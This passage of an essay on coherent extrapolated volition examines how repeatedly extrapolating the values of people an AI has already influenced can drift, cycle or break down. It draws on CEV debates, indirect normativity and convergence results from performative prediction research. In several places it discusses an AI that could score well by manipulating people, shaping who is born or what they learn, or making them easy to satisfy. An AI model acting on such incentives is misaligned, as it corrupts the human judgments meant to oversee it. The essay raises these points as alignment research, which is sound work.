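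As a compromise, nigerweiss suggested a cap of two or three steps between a person and their extrapolated self, which the extrapolation could later raise or lower. Letting the extrapolation change the cap gives up much of the protection, because people who have moved three steps may well want three more. The cap also doesn't limit how large each step is. If every run starts from the people alive at the time, a cap of three steps per run doesn't limit the total over many runs. To limit the total, the count would have to start from a fixed population.

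Another option is to limit what the AI does and let people's values go on changing. TsviBT reads "coherent" as applying to the different versions of one person. The AI would then act only on things the person would want under nearly any reasonable extrapolation, such as an end to involuntary death. Under this rule the AI wouldn't destroy all life for Armstrong 7, because the earlier versions would object. It also wouldn't act on anything that only the later versions understood.

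Carinthium proposed telling growth from drift by having the AI stage an argument between a person's first self and last. If Armstrong 7 could convince Armstrong 1, Armstrong 7's values would stand, and if only the versions up to Armstrong 4 could, the extrapolation would stop there. Viliam Bur asked whether hypnosis would count as convincing, since Armstrong 7's society might consider it an ethical and efficient way to talk to lesser minds. Carinthium replied that neither side could use a method that the other would regard as brainwashing if they knew all the facts. But khafra pointed out that giving Armstrong 1 every fact would amount to showing him the whole argument, so the AI would have to pick out the morally relevant facts, and an AI that could do that reliably wouldn't need CEV. Carinthium accepted that some racists might remain unconvinced, and that their extrapolated values would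 then be racist.

The staged argument is the only one of these proposals based on why people changed rather than how far they moved, so it is the only one that could allow a long series of good changes. It depends on distinguishing persuasion from manipulation, which is also the hardest part of the original problem.

### The order of the arguments

The outcome of the staged argument might also depend on what Armstrong 1 heard first. A commenter called seed objected that no human brain can hold all knowledge, so an AI that extrapolates what someone would want if they "knew more" has to choose which information to give them and in what order. A person might care more about others after hearing a hundred heartwarming stories, and less after a hundred stories of people treating each other badly.

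The same stories could leave a person with very different values depending on their order. In a simple model, a number between 0 and 1 represents how much someone cares about strangers, starting at 0.5. Each heartwarming story moves it halfway to 1, and each cynical story moves it halfway to 0. A heartwarming story followed by a cynical one takes the number to 0.75 and then 0.375, while the reverse order takes it to 0.25 and then 0.625. If the person hears a hundred stories of one kind and then a hundred of the other, the number ends up very close to 0 when the cynical stories come last and very close to 1 when the heartwarming ones do.

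The order in which a person learns things can affect their conclusions when one experience changes how they receive the next. Someone who gave each piece of evidence a fixed weight and added it all up would reach the same conclusion in any order. A LessWrong commenter called Marcello raised the problem of order in 2008, in reply to Yudkowsky's essays on metaethics. He suggested that a person's mood on hearing an argument might affect which arguments they came to trust, and saw no particular reason to expect the extrapolation to be coherent.

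Carlsmith thinks this kind of dependence might survive even in a person who eventually learns everything. He also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. A reader would think it had helped them see more clearly, while their friends might call it brainwashing. If value depends only on what the idealized person ends up wanting, no independent fact settles whether the idealization should include reading the novel.

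CEV has a partial defence, because the AI can extrapolate someone many times with the arguments in different orders. If the results differ widely, which Yudkowsky calls spread, the AI should leave the question alone. Carlsmith allows that many orders might produce roughly the same values. Even if they don't, he expects very few of his possible idealized selves to want to spend their lives eating bricks, so they could still agree to rule some things out.

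This check isn't available between runs. Nancy Lebovitz remarked in reply to Armstrong that people's values come partly from experience, and that there is a limit to how much anyone can extrapolate about experience they haven't had. This is a good reason to consult people again after they have lived with a result, but a population goes through its history only once. If it ended ageing before it settled its views on having children, nobody would see what it would have decided in the opposite order. A series of runs that settled firmly might have settled somewhere else after a different first decade.

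Carlsmith still sees a use for reflection. He treats his possible idealized selves as advisers and insists that he chooses which ones to listen to. When a friend was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be a villain like Voldemort, Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self. Armstrong 1 could reject Armstrong 7 on the same grounds. But a later population could also reject the first one, so this doesn't settle whose choice the AI should follow.

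### Few endings for many starts

Armstrong thought that too much convergence would be a bad sign, even though one might expect a good procedure to bring people together if reflection often led them to different places. If the CEV process has only a small set of attractors, he wrote, the process determines the outcome more than people's initial values do.

Cousin_it answered that a small set might mean there is an objective morality, which everyone finds if they think for long enough. Armstrong replied with an example of ten trillion moral starting points and a thousand attractors. He thought that a thousand attractors would refute the idea of one true morality, and that the process would still be "clearly flawed". On average, ten billion starting points would lead to each attractor. It takes about 43 yes-or-no questions to pick out one of ten trillion starting points, and only 10 to pick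 out one of a thousand attractors, so most of what distinguished people at the start would not affect where they finished.

Gjm asked why having few endpoints would be a flaw, since most searches for the best solution have only a few acceptable ones, even with infinitely many starting points. Larks suggested that morality might have several right answers. Freivogel also saw the small number of endpoints in his simulations as a point in favour of reflective equilibrium.

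Gjm's reply seems right about the numbers alone. A good arithmetic teacher leads pupils with many different wrong answers to the same right one, and nobody complains that their starting beliefs had too little influence. But a cult can turn many different people into one kind of believer just as reliably. To find out which of these an extrapolation resembles, one could apply different procedures to the same people. If many reasonable procedures led to the same few endings, that would suggest that the endings reflect something about people or about morality. If each procedure had its own endings, Armstrong's worry would be justified. A commenter on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* denies that all human values fall into a single attractor on reflection. If there are several attractors, the choice of procedure may decide which one people reach, and people who have already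 been through one procedure are poorly placed to judge whether it was the right one.

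## The case for consulting only people the AI has not changed

People who have spent decades living with an AI's decisions may be poor judges of them, because those decisions helped shape who they are. One way to avoid this problem is to consult only people as they were before the AI acted. That would cut the feedback loop, but it would also give the people of one moment lasting authority over everyone born afterwards.

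### An answer that depends on itself

Yudkowsky worried about an infinite recursion that comes from trying to spare people future regret. He wanted coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to change a rule now if people would predictably scream at it later, but their reaction depends partly on the rule.

An AI could avoid repeated extrapolation by searching for a self-consistent rule, one that people would accept after living with it. In the simple formula x → μ + εx, this means solving for the fixed point directly instead of approaching it run by run. But a rule can be self-consistent either because it is good or because it changes the people who would have objected, for example by leaving them unable to protest.

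If the AI consults only the first population, nothing it does later can alter the evidence. This makes ε equal to 0 in the formula, and every run gives μ, the values people would hold if left alone.

### Why start with the people alive now

Arbital's entry on CEV proposes starting with currently existing people, partly out of caution, and including others later if those people's extrapolated wishes favor it. Other mammals, for example, might have very strange extrapolated preferences, which would count in the decision if the animals were included from the start.

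Another argument is that people can agree on a procedure more easily before they know its result. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron might both let an AI work it out from the evidence, especially if it hasn't done so yet. This favours one early run over many, because nobody knows before the first run whose wishes will prevail. Once everyone has seen the result, those who lost have a reason to demand a different base for the second.

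Repeated runs add the worry that the population may change between them. Suppose 30% of people favour some plan, and between runs a quarter of the population dies and is replaced by a new generation, 90% of whom favour it. Support rises to 45% at the next run and 56% at the one after, though nobody has changed their mind. CEV isn't a simple majority vote, but a shift like this would raise most measures of agreement. An AI that scores well by finding agreement would score higher if it influenced who is born and what they learn. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when value-learning agents have this kind of incentive, and described an "indifferent" agent that lacks it. An AI without the incentive could still cause the same shift by accident, for instance through the schools it ran.

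Keeping the base fixed removes both problems if the AI records the population early enough. But an AI able to study billions of minds in detail would probably have influenced some of them already.

Designers could fix the base in several ways.

| Design | Whom the AI consults | What can change later |
|---|---|---|
| One run | Everyone alive at the start, once | Only what the first result allows |
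| Stored record | The recorded minds of those people, at every run | The method and the known facts |
| Protected setting | People from the start, or models of them, as they go on reflecting | The people, through their own reflection |

### One run

If the AI extrapolates the first population's wishes only once and acts on the result from then on, that result has to cover circumstances nobody has faced yet. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, the AI researcher Bill Hibbard (2005) objected to computing a "final" volition in advance, arguing that all of history suggests a process without a final end. He also doubted that one volition could fit the whole range of futures an AI might predict.

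Hibbard preferred an AI that keeps interacting with people. It would learn to recognise human happiness and unhappiness, combine them across everyone, and give heavy weight to future happiness. That would keep the AI responsive, but the AI could also score well by making future people easy to please, an incentive that a fixed base removes.

His criticism fits the single-run design better than it fits Yudkowsky's intentions. Yudkowsky saw CEV as a way to give humanity time to grow up. If the first population wanted later people to have a say, the result of a single run could provide for that.

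### A stored record

A stored record would let the AI extrapolate the same people's values again with better methods. If someone discovered a fact relevant to an old decision, the AI could work out what the recorded people would want given that fact. Differences between runs would also be easier to interpret, because with a fixed record they must come from new methods or new facts.

The result then depends on the quality of the record. Alex Flint, who has written about the gaps in CEV, imagines a table of how often each word follows each other word in his tweets. He doubts that even an advanced future method could get far by extrapolating from it. Years of audio and video would contain much more, but a model built from them might still leave out whatever allows a person to become wiser, and Flint thinks nobody has a theory of what that is. This is a reason to store the raw data as well as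 the model, so that later researchers can build a better one, though they could not recover anything the recording missed.

The limits of a record are clearest with infants. Yudkowsky points out that nothing in a six-month-old's mind specifies that it will become an adult human, so extrapolating from that mind alone might produce something else entirely. The AI would have to supply an imagined upbringing, and its choice of upbringing would determine much of the result.

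The AI can still change how it interprets the people in the record, even though it can't change them. A misreading that suited the AI would be hard to catch once those people had died.

### Reflection in a protected setting

A designer can also describe a situation in which people would work out what they want, and have the AI aim for what they would conclude. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this way of specifying a goal "indirect normativity". Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a possible world as how good someone would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection".

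In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to make this idea precise. In his proposal, an AI's designers record how a person responds to what they see and hear, and take the simplest model that fits the recording. They define the AI's goal as whatever the modelled person would eventually decide in an imaginary environment, given a powerful computer and as much time as they needed. Christiano didn't think this adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

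The AI only has to reason about how the process would come out, as a mathematician can reason about a calculation too long to carry out. Once the definition is complete, nothing the AI does in the world can change the outcome. Such a definition protects the base more firmly than a stored record does, because it also fixes the method.

Consulting only people the AI has not changed also means that a bad choice of person or setting can't be corrected from outside. A commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a post about this approach, thought the person would have to be above some threshold of intelligence, since "A village fool would fail". The commenter asked how anyone could be sure that a reasonably intelligent human was above it.

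*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* raises a different objection, that the scheme hands the whole problem to simulated people. The alternative is to identify the procedure by which humans make choices, idealize it by its own criteria and give the AI the result. That would explain more, but nobody knows how to do it. Handing the problem over is practical because people facing a possible catastrophe could concentrate on surviving it and leave the philosophy to the simulated people, who would have more time.

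Isolation might also distort the person. Yudkowsky did not want CEV to extrapolate who people would become "alone in a padded cell", because they grow partly through each other. A simulated society would avoid that isolation but could develop destructive social pressures. Yudkowsky also wanted the models not to be sentient, because a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be a person. He worried that this restriction could bias the results, including conclusions about which simulations count as sentient.

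### A chain of later selves

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, has the reflection take place in the real world instead of an imaginary room. It is mainly about how to get an AI to report truthfully what it knows, but an appendix describes how truthful answers could define a goal.

A person today can't judge the far future but can judge possible versions of themselves tomorrow. One version might exist if the AI locks the door tonight and another if it doesn't. The person questions the AI about both, learns, for example, that one has missed a meal, and picks the version they would rather trust with the next decision. This delegate is H1. The AI then predicts whom H1 would pick, which gives H2, and continues for a very long time. Finally, it chooses the action that the last delegate would like best. The AI doesn't need to know in detail what that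 delegate will value, as long as it keeps people safe and acquires influence that they can use once they have decided what they value. The scheme assumes that keeping people safe and fairly happy in the meantime is relatively easy.

The later delegates have lived with the AI, so they are not strictly unchanged. The protection comes from separating the person who judges a world from the people who live in it. If the AI asked the inhabitants of a future world how much they liked it, it could get a good answer by making them easy to satisfy. Under the proposal, someone outside that world judges it by questioning the AI, so making the inhabitants easy to satisfy would not improve the judgment.

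Slow manipulation is harder to stop. In the researchers' example, someone watches a ten-second advertisement and five years later decides to devote themselves to making paperclips, although nothing in between looked wrong. The researchers would have the AI consider all the other advertisements the person might have watched. If the person had no reason beforehand to prefer one of a thousand advertisements, and only one leads to the devotion to paperclips, the AI would give that conclusion a weight of one in a thousand, even if the person watched that one.

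The researchers also give a case in which averaging fails. Suppose people slowly go mad in most kinds of atmosphere and reason well only in the one they are used to. Averaging over all possible atmospheres would then favour the conclusions people reach when mad. The researchers would therefore prefer conditions like those humans are adapted to, rather than just trusting whatever would have happened without their intervention, because other manipulators might be at work. Arbital adds that if the AI did nothing, people might ruin their own minds while trying to improve them. A population that the AI has left alone may therefore still be a bad one to consult.

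Small mistakes could also accumulate. If each day's choice carried a one-in-10,000 chance of an error that nobody corrected, the chance of a century of daily choices without an error would be about 3%. The researchers reply that ordinary life is the same "bucket brigade", since everyone's choices today affect who they will be tomorrow. That is true, but a mistake matters more when a powerful AI acts on it. The seven versions in *Mahatma Armstrong* also approved of one another step by step.

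### What the first population cannot supply

Yudkowsky asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. If the AI always extrapolated the values of the same fixed group of people, everyone holding that veto would soon be dead. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who program an AI to value glorious death in battle. Extrapolation is meant to correct that mistake, but if it failed, later people would have no way to report the failure.

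Defenders of a fixed base can reply that the first people care about their descendants, so their extrapolated wishes may tell the AI to listen to those descendants too. The descendants would then have a voice only because the first people chose to give them one, and listening to them would restart the feedback loop. Yudkowsky thought that some key decisions rightfully belong to the people alive at the start, because they create and become the minds that come later, but he wanted those decisions to stay open to rethinking.

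The first population's blind spots are a harder problem than its factual errors. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* suggested that many people may be caught up in status games that make them want to freeze their moral views against further reflection. A record of their values would preserve that wish too, and better information might not remove it, because the wish need not rest on a factual mistake. If people changed by the AI were also consulted, the wish could fade as the status games ended, although the AI might have ended them for its own convenience.

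Flint accepts that people can become wiser by contemplating, talking with good friends and living varied lives, but he doubts that an AI can reproduce this by putting a model of a person through the same changes. He imagines researchers who believe in astrology and adjust their simulated world until the planets govern people's fates. A person who spent ages in that world would come out believing in astrology. Real researchers would also build in their own assumptions, perhaps ones so basic that they didn't recognise them as assumptions. Real experience can contradict what the researchers believe, but simulated experience can do so only where they left room for it.

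He also considers first building a simpler AI that works out what people mean by their instructions, then asking it to fill in the details of CEV. He thinks this fails because nobody yet has a clear meaning in mind for it to find. If the designers refuse to look at the result, as some versions of CEV recommend, they could not tell nonsense from unfamiliar wisdom. One reply is that each well-designed layer of indirection can still improve somewhat on writing values in directly.

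This objection also applies to repeated runs on living people, since every run extrapolates from a model. It is more serious for a fixed base, because with an open base, people's own growth between runs can correct the model's errors. But that growth is mixed with whatever changes the AI caused in them.

### Giving the original record one voice among several

A designer can consult both the first population and the current one. When μ and ε are both 1, the simple formula gives results that rise without limit. If each result is instead a weighted average of that formula and a stored record that always gives 1, the results settle at 1/w, where w is the record's weight. They settle at 2 if the record has half the weight, and at 10 if it has a tenth. A small weight on the record is therefore enough to stop the drift, but not to keep the results close to where they started.

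The record could instead be used to vote on results that others produce. Arbital describes such a check for a single run, in case most of humanity turns out to be selfish even after extrapolation. The AI extrapolates everyone, then separately extrapolates the people who contributed to building it, and the contributors can only accept or reject the first result. They must judge whether it is too horrible to allow, not whether they could get something better. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would, given the power, ignore everyone else's welfare. If the contributors reject that too, the AI shuts down.

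The same structure would suit repeated runs, with the recorded population replacing the contributors. Current people would make proposals, and the recorded people could block only those they found intolerable. The recorded people's values would have to be extrapolated before they voted, since Greeks with their original values might reject any future without enough glorious deaths. Designers could also spread the vote over many people, as researchers at the Alignment Research Center suggest when any single delegate might be unusually likely to choose badly.

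Such a check, like a Schelling fence, works only if later populations can't remove it, but then they can't correct its mistakes either. Yudkowsky guessed that the system people chose to succeed CEV would contain a Bill of Rights, possibly one that would bind every later system even if people changed their minds. He refused to write it himself because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

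## When a population that reacts to the AI makes the loop converge, cycle or break down

Whether repeated runs converge depends on how much people change when the AI acts on a different result, and how much the next result changes when people do. If a gap of 1 between two results leads to a gap of 0.5 between the two populations, and that leads to a gap of 0.5 between the next two results, the gap has halved and will keep halving. If it grows to 2 instead, the loop diverges. Researchers in performative prediction, who study models that change the people they describe, have proved when each happens.

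### How far the comparison holds

Researchers write θ for the model that an institution such as a bank fits to its data, and D(θ) for the population once the institution uses that model. For value extrapolation, θ would be the result of a run, and D(θ) would be the people who have lived under that result.

The two loops alternate the same steps, so the conditions for convergence carry over fairly well. But nobody can check an extrapolation the way a bank checks its forecasts, so claims about accuracy transfer poorly.

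Perdomo and colleagues also assume that a population's response to a model never changes, so the same model used at two different dates produces the same population. But human responses change with history. For example, people offered an end to ageing for the first time would probably react differently from people whose grandparents turned it down.

### The condition for settling

The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues uses three quantities. The first, ε, is the population's sensitivity. If two models are a distance d apart, the populations they produce differ by at most εd. This difference is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance the data points must move to turn one population into the other.

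The other two quantities describe the loss, the score the institution tries to minimize. The strong convexity γ measures how steeply the loss rises away from the best-fitting model. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data shift a little.

If ε < γ/β, repeated refitting converges to the same stable point from any starting point. After t rounds, the distance to that point is at most (εβ/γ)^t times the initial distance.

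The proof is short. Write G(θ) for the model that best fits D(θ), and compare two models, θ and θ′. At G(θ′), the loss on D(θ′) has slope zero, because that is its lowest point. The population D(θ) lies within ε|θ − θ′| of D(θ′), so on D(θ) the slope at that same point is at most βε|θ − θ′|. But strong convexity makes the slope there at least γ times the distance to the lowest point for D(θ), which is G(θ). So γ|G(θ) − G(θ′)| ≤ βε|θ − θ′|, and therefore

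|G(θ) − G(θ′)| ≤ (εβ/γ) |θ − θ′|.

This version of the proof assumes that the best fit is not at the edge of the permitted range; the full proof also covers the edge. Each round multiplies the gap between any two starting points by at most εβ/γ, which later papers call ρ. If ρ is below 1, refitting is a contraction, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem there is exactly one fixed point, and repeated refitting approaches it from any starting point.

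For the one-line example x → μ + εx, if the loss is the squared difference between the result and what people hold, γ and β are both 2, so the theorem gives the same limit of 1 on the size of ε as before. The example converges at exactly the rate the theorem guarantees, so nobody could prove a faster general rate.

For value extrapolation, β/γ would be the factor by which extrapolation multiplies differences between populations. The loop could settle even if people reacted strongly to the AI, as long as reflection reduced those differences enough. With a reaction of 1.5 and an extrapolation that halves differences, ρ is 0.75. But with a reaction of only 0.3 and an extrapolation that multiplies differences by four, ρ is 1.2. An extrapolation that depends heavily on the order in which people hear arguments might well magnify differences that much. Yudkowsky's hope that people agree more as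 they learn more amounts to a hope that β/γ is small.

Settling can also take a long time. When ρ is 0.5, ten runs cut the distance to the stable point about a thousandfold, but when ρ is 0.9, it takes 22 runs to cut it to a tenth. With a run every ten years, that is more than two centuries. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, refitting reaches the stable point only in the limit, so in practice people stop when the updates fall below some threshold. When ρ is close to 1, the updates can be that small while the result is still far from the stable point. With ρ at 0.99, two successive results may differ by only 0.01 with 0.99 of movement still to come.

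### Noise and a moving target

An AI would never measure a population perfectly. Perdomo and colleagues show that refitting on samples still works if the samples are large enough and ε is below half the usual limit, but the model then ends up near the stable point instead of on it. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) requires the same condition, ρ < 1, and reduces the noise by averaging over rounds. The averaging should start only after a settling-in period, because starting too early keeps too much of the first model. Averaging all the runs of an extrapolation would likewise give the programmers' first guess a lasting influence on the answer.

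In *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), the model only partly shapes the data. The parameter α is 0 when the model has its full influence and rises as that influence weakens, and ρ is multiplied by 1 − α. At α = 0.5, the population can be twice as sensitive as at α = 0 and the loop will still settle. Giving a stored record of the first population some weight in each run has the same effect, which is why giving it half the weight stopped a loop that otherwise rose forever.

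The stable point in that paper can also move from round to round. This is more realistic for human values, since people would change even if the AI did nothing. The loop then never settles, but each refit still closes the same proportion of the gap. If the stable point moves by d between runs, the result therefore trails it by at most d/(1 − ρ). With ρ at 0.5, the AI would lag about two runs behind.

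### When the condition fails

Perdomo and colleagues use the one-line example with μ = 1 to show that ε must be below the limit. If ε is 2, a loop that starts at 0 goes to 1, 3, 7 and 15. The loop has a fixed point at −1, but it stays there only if it starts exactly there. A loop that starts at −1.01 goes to −1.02, −1.04 and −1.08.

The theorem's other assumptions matter as much. Suppose the AI chooses a number θ between −1 and 1 to minimize yθ, where people's position y is εθ. For a fixed y, this loss is linear in θ, so it is not strongly convex. The AI chooses −1 whenever y is slightly positive and 1 whenever y is slightly negative. For any positive ε, however small, θ therefore alternates between 1 and −1 forever, because the AI responds to a tiny change in people with the largest change it can make. An extrapolation that gave everything to whichever side was slightly ahead would have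 the same fault, even if people hardly reacted to it.

People can also change position abruptly. In another of their examples, everyone is at 0 if the result is a half or more and at 1 if it is less. The results alternate between 1 and 0, and there is no fixed point.

A loop can settle without meeting the theorem's condition. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using 18,357 real credit records and let the simulated applicants adjust three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines. Refitting settled within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to settle when it was large. By their calculation, only the smallest value they tried, 0.01, met the condition, but a later simulation built on theirs settled with ε at 25.

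Several remedies reuse older data. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, refit on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one, and prove that this converges for a wider class of problems. The one-line example suggests why. With ε = −1, the usual loop keeps swinging between 0 and 1. If each run instead fits the average of the last two populations, the results go 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.63, 0.56, 0.41, 0.52 and settle at 0.5. But with ε = 1, the same averaging only slows the rise, from 1 per run to about two-thirds. Averaging reduces swings because the errors in recent populations point in opposite directions and partly cancel, but in a drifting loop they all point the same way.

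In the example where people jump between 0 and 1, fitting the average of all past populations gives 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on. These results converge to 0.5, but the people keep jumping between the two extremes. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) counts such a sequence as stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data that the sequence produced. That may be enough for a music platform, but it would be an odd measure of success for an AI guiding humanity, because the result can hold steady while the population stays in permanent upheaval.

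Strong reactions remain the hardest case. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that the 2020 analysis leaves out continuous responses with ρ far above 1, and looks for ways to stabilize a loop in few rounds. Keeping the number of rounds low would matter even more for extrapolation, because each round would take up part of people's lives.

### People who remember earlier results

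In the cases so far, people have reacted only to the latest result. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the next population depend on the present one as well. In its example, people's next position is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is their present position and θ is the latest result. Refitting sets θ equal to d, so the next result is 1 + 2εθ. The loop then needs ε below 1/2 to converge, whereas any ε below 1 would be enough if people's next position didn't depend on their present one.

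Even when both loops settle, they settle at different values. With ε at 0.4, the results approach 1.67 without memory and 5 with it. With ε at 0.5, the loop without memory settles at 2, while the loop with memory rises by 1 every run. In that second case, someone who estimated people's immediate reaction correctly but overlooked what they carry over from earlier years would expect the loop to settle when it would actually drift.

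In general, Brown and colleagues prove convergence when ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1. They also consider an institution that refits its model only after the population has stopped changing. In their example, waiting doesn't raise the limit on ε. If the AI holds θ fixed, people eventually reach (1 + εθ)/(1 − ε), so each refit multiplies the gap by ε/(1 − ε), which is below 1 only if ε is below a half. A longer interval between runs would show more clearly how people had responded, but it would not make a runaway loop settle.

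Memory can also help a loop settle. In another of their models, the population moves only part of the way towards its new position each round. If people who react with ε = −1 move halfway, the loop settles at 0.5 at once instead of swinging forever. If ε is 1, the results still rise forever, but by 0.5 per run instead of 1. So people who change slowly protect a loop from swings, while people whose earlier changes add to the latest one make drift more likely. Real populations probably do some of both.

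Brown and colleagues also simulated three groups that learned about the lender's model at different speeds. The quickest group reacted to the current model, the second group to the previous model, and the slowest to the model before that. With ε at 25, the quickest group received about 2% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds, after which the difference disappeared. With extrapolation, groups that adapted sooner might likewise shape the early results, and the others would then have to adapt to a world arranged partly to suit the quicker groups. The lender's model also reached high accuracy long before it stopped changing, so high accuracy did not show that the loop had settled.

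Brown and colleagues admit that an institution controls its loss function but has no clear way to check how strongly people react, or even whether they respond by a fixed rule. They recommend reading the guarantees as conditional, meaning that refitting is sensible if people do not react too strongly.

### Several systems at once

Suppose two companies each run their own extrapolation on the same people and act on it. People's position is 1 + 0.6a + 0.6b, where a and b are the two results. Either company alone would have a ρ of 0.6 and settle at 2.5. When both fit the same people, a and b are equal, so the combined factor is 1.2 and both results grow without limit. Each company could test its own influence and wrongly conclude that the loop is safe.

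Refitting by several institutions can converge. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) uses a joint condition under which they all approach a unique equilibrium. With one institution, this condition becomes the familiar limit on ε. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied how convergence can fail, with hedge funds as their motivating example. Each fund predicts a price and trades on its prediction, which moves the price.

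In this model, every system predicts an outcome from the same features, and the outcome moves against the predictions. Each round, instead of refitting completely, a system shifts some weight towards the features that would have reduced its error, and a learning rate sets how far. The model has a single stable point, which is also the best one, and the systems reach it if their learning rates are small enough. But for any fixed learning rate, their behaviour can become chaotic once their combined influence passes a threshold.

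Chaos here means that, for a vast set of starting points, the paths from any two come arbitrarily close to each other again and again but keep separating. In one simulation, the weight on the first feature starts at 0.2 and the stable point is 0.7. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a combined influence of 14, the weight moves to about 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47, without settling or swinging regularly. Adding noise to the measurements didn't change the general behaviour.

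With that learning rate, their formula implies that the stable point stops attracting nearby starting points when the combined influence exceeds about 8.5. If each system had an influence of 1, eight could settle but nine could not, even though no individual system had become less careful. Halving the learning rate would raise the threshold, but adding enough systems would still exceed it.

The chaos theorem also covers a single system with enough influence, which is closer to the AI in Yudkowsky's proposal. Chaotic results would stay within bounds, so they would not look like drift, and an observer could mistake them for noise or for people changing their minds. Small, slow updates remedy the chaos in this model, but they would not help against drift, as the example of people who move only halfway shows.

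### Forecasts that come true

Economists argued about a similar loop decades earlier. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern held that economic forecasting was impossible because people would react to any authoritative forecast in ways that changed the outcome. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, replied that forecasters can allow for the effect of publishing a forecast.

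Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, explain Simon's argument with a drawing. The bottom of a square shows the published forecast of a candidate's vote share, from 0 to 1, and the side shows the share she actually gets. Every forecast leads to some actual share, so the voters' response is a line from the left edge to the right edge. A forecast comes true wherever this line meets the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. If the response has no jumps, the line can't cross the square without touching the diagonal, so at least one forecast comes true after it is published. If the response can jump, there may be no such forecast, as with a single voter who always does the opposite of a yes-or-no forecast.

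Perdomo and colleagues have a similar result for refitting. If the models lie in a bounded range and the loss is convex and continuous, a stable point exists however large ε is. The conditions for a fixed point to exist are therefore much weaker than the conditions for convergence, and a loop may have a fixed point that it never reaches.

For example, suppose people react against the result x. They are at 1 if x is 0.4 or less, at 0 if x is 0.6 or more, and at 3 − 5x in between. Now suppose they follow the result instead. They are at 0 if x is 0.4 or less, at 1 if x is 0.6 or more, and at 5x − 2 in between. In both cases 0.5 is a fixed point.

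| Population | Start | Next results |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts against the result | 0.49 | 0.55, 0.25, 1, 0, 1, 0 … |
| Follows the result | 0.49 | 0.45, 0.25, 0, 0 … |
| Follows the result | 0.51 | 0.55, 0.75, 1, 1 … |

Followers have two further fixed points, at 0 and 1, and a difference of 0.02 at the start determines which one they reach. An AI that calculated a fixed point in advance instead of approaching it run by run could choose any of the three, and the fixed-point argument gives no reason to prefer one.

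The AI would also have to know how people respond. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster needs every equation of the economy, including how far people will believe the forecast, so a correct forecast could exist without anyone ever finding it. He cites Rothschild's 1964 work on farm prices, where farmers plant according to the price they expect and the harvest then changes the price. The price swings less and less until it settles if the public forecast is perfect, but never reaches equilibrium if the forecast is imperfect. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not even exist in well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

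Palacio-Vera also distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and savers in a bank run are trackers. If trackers all believe a forecast, it can come true even if no correct private forecast was possible. So if people tended to want whatever they thought others wanted, almost any extrapolation that a trusted AI announced could turn out to be right. Yudkowsky's rule that the AI should not show people its reasoning would give some protection, but people could still guess its reasoning from its actions.

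### Cycles without any change of mind

A loop can also cycle when people don't react to the AI. Suppose there are three groups of equal size and three possible arrangements for society.

| Group | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Society starts with A. In each run, the AI looks for an arrangement that a majority prefers to the current one and adopts it. Groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so the first run leads to C. Groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so the second leads to B. Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so the third returns to A. The cycle never ends, although two-thirds of the population supports each move. This is known as Condorcet's paradox.

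In von Weizsäcker's setting, a population could cycle only because living in a new state changed its preferences. Here nobody's preferences change, so the loop would still cycle if the AI consulted only people it had not influenced, or a stored record of the first population.

Requiring more than two-thirds support for each move would stop this cycle, but society would then stay at A only because it started there. Longer cycles could still pass that threshold. With four groups and four arrangements in the same rotating pattern, each move has 75% support, and with ten of each it has 90%. A threshold above (n − 1)/n would prevent any cycle among n arrangements, because each person must object to at least one move in the cycle. When n is large, that is close to requiring unanimity.

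An AI that compared all three arrangements in a single run would find that each loses to another, and Yudkowsky's rule for muddled wishes would then have it leave the matter alone. The cycle appears only when each run compares the present state with one alternative and finds a clear majority for the alternative. Coherent extrapolated volition also counts how strongly people feel. If the AI can add up those strengths on a common scale, the totals can't form a cycle, but they can tie. They would tie exactly if the three groups had the same strengths of feeling for their first, second and third choices. Comparing one person's strength of feeling with another's is also difficult.

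If the AI stops only after a fixed number of runs, the outcome depends on that number: C after one, B after two, A after three. The cycle could also end because people adapt. If group 1 got used to C and came to prefer it to B, there would no longer be a majority for leaving C, and society would stay there. The feedback that causes trouble in other loops would make this one converge, but the outcome would depend on which group happened to adapt first.

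### A stable result need not be right

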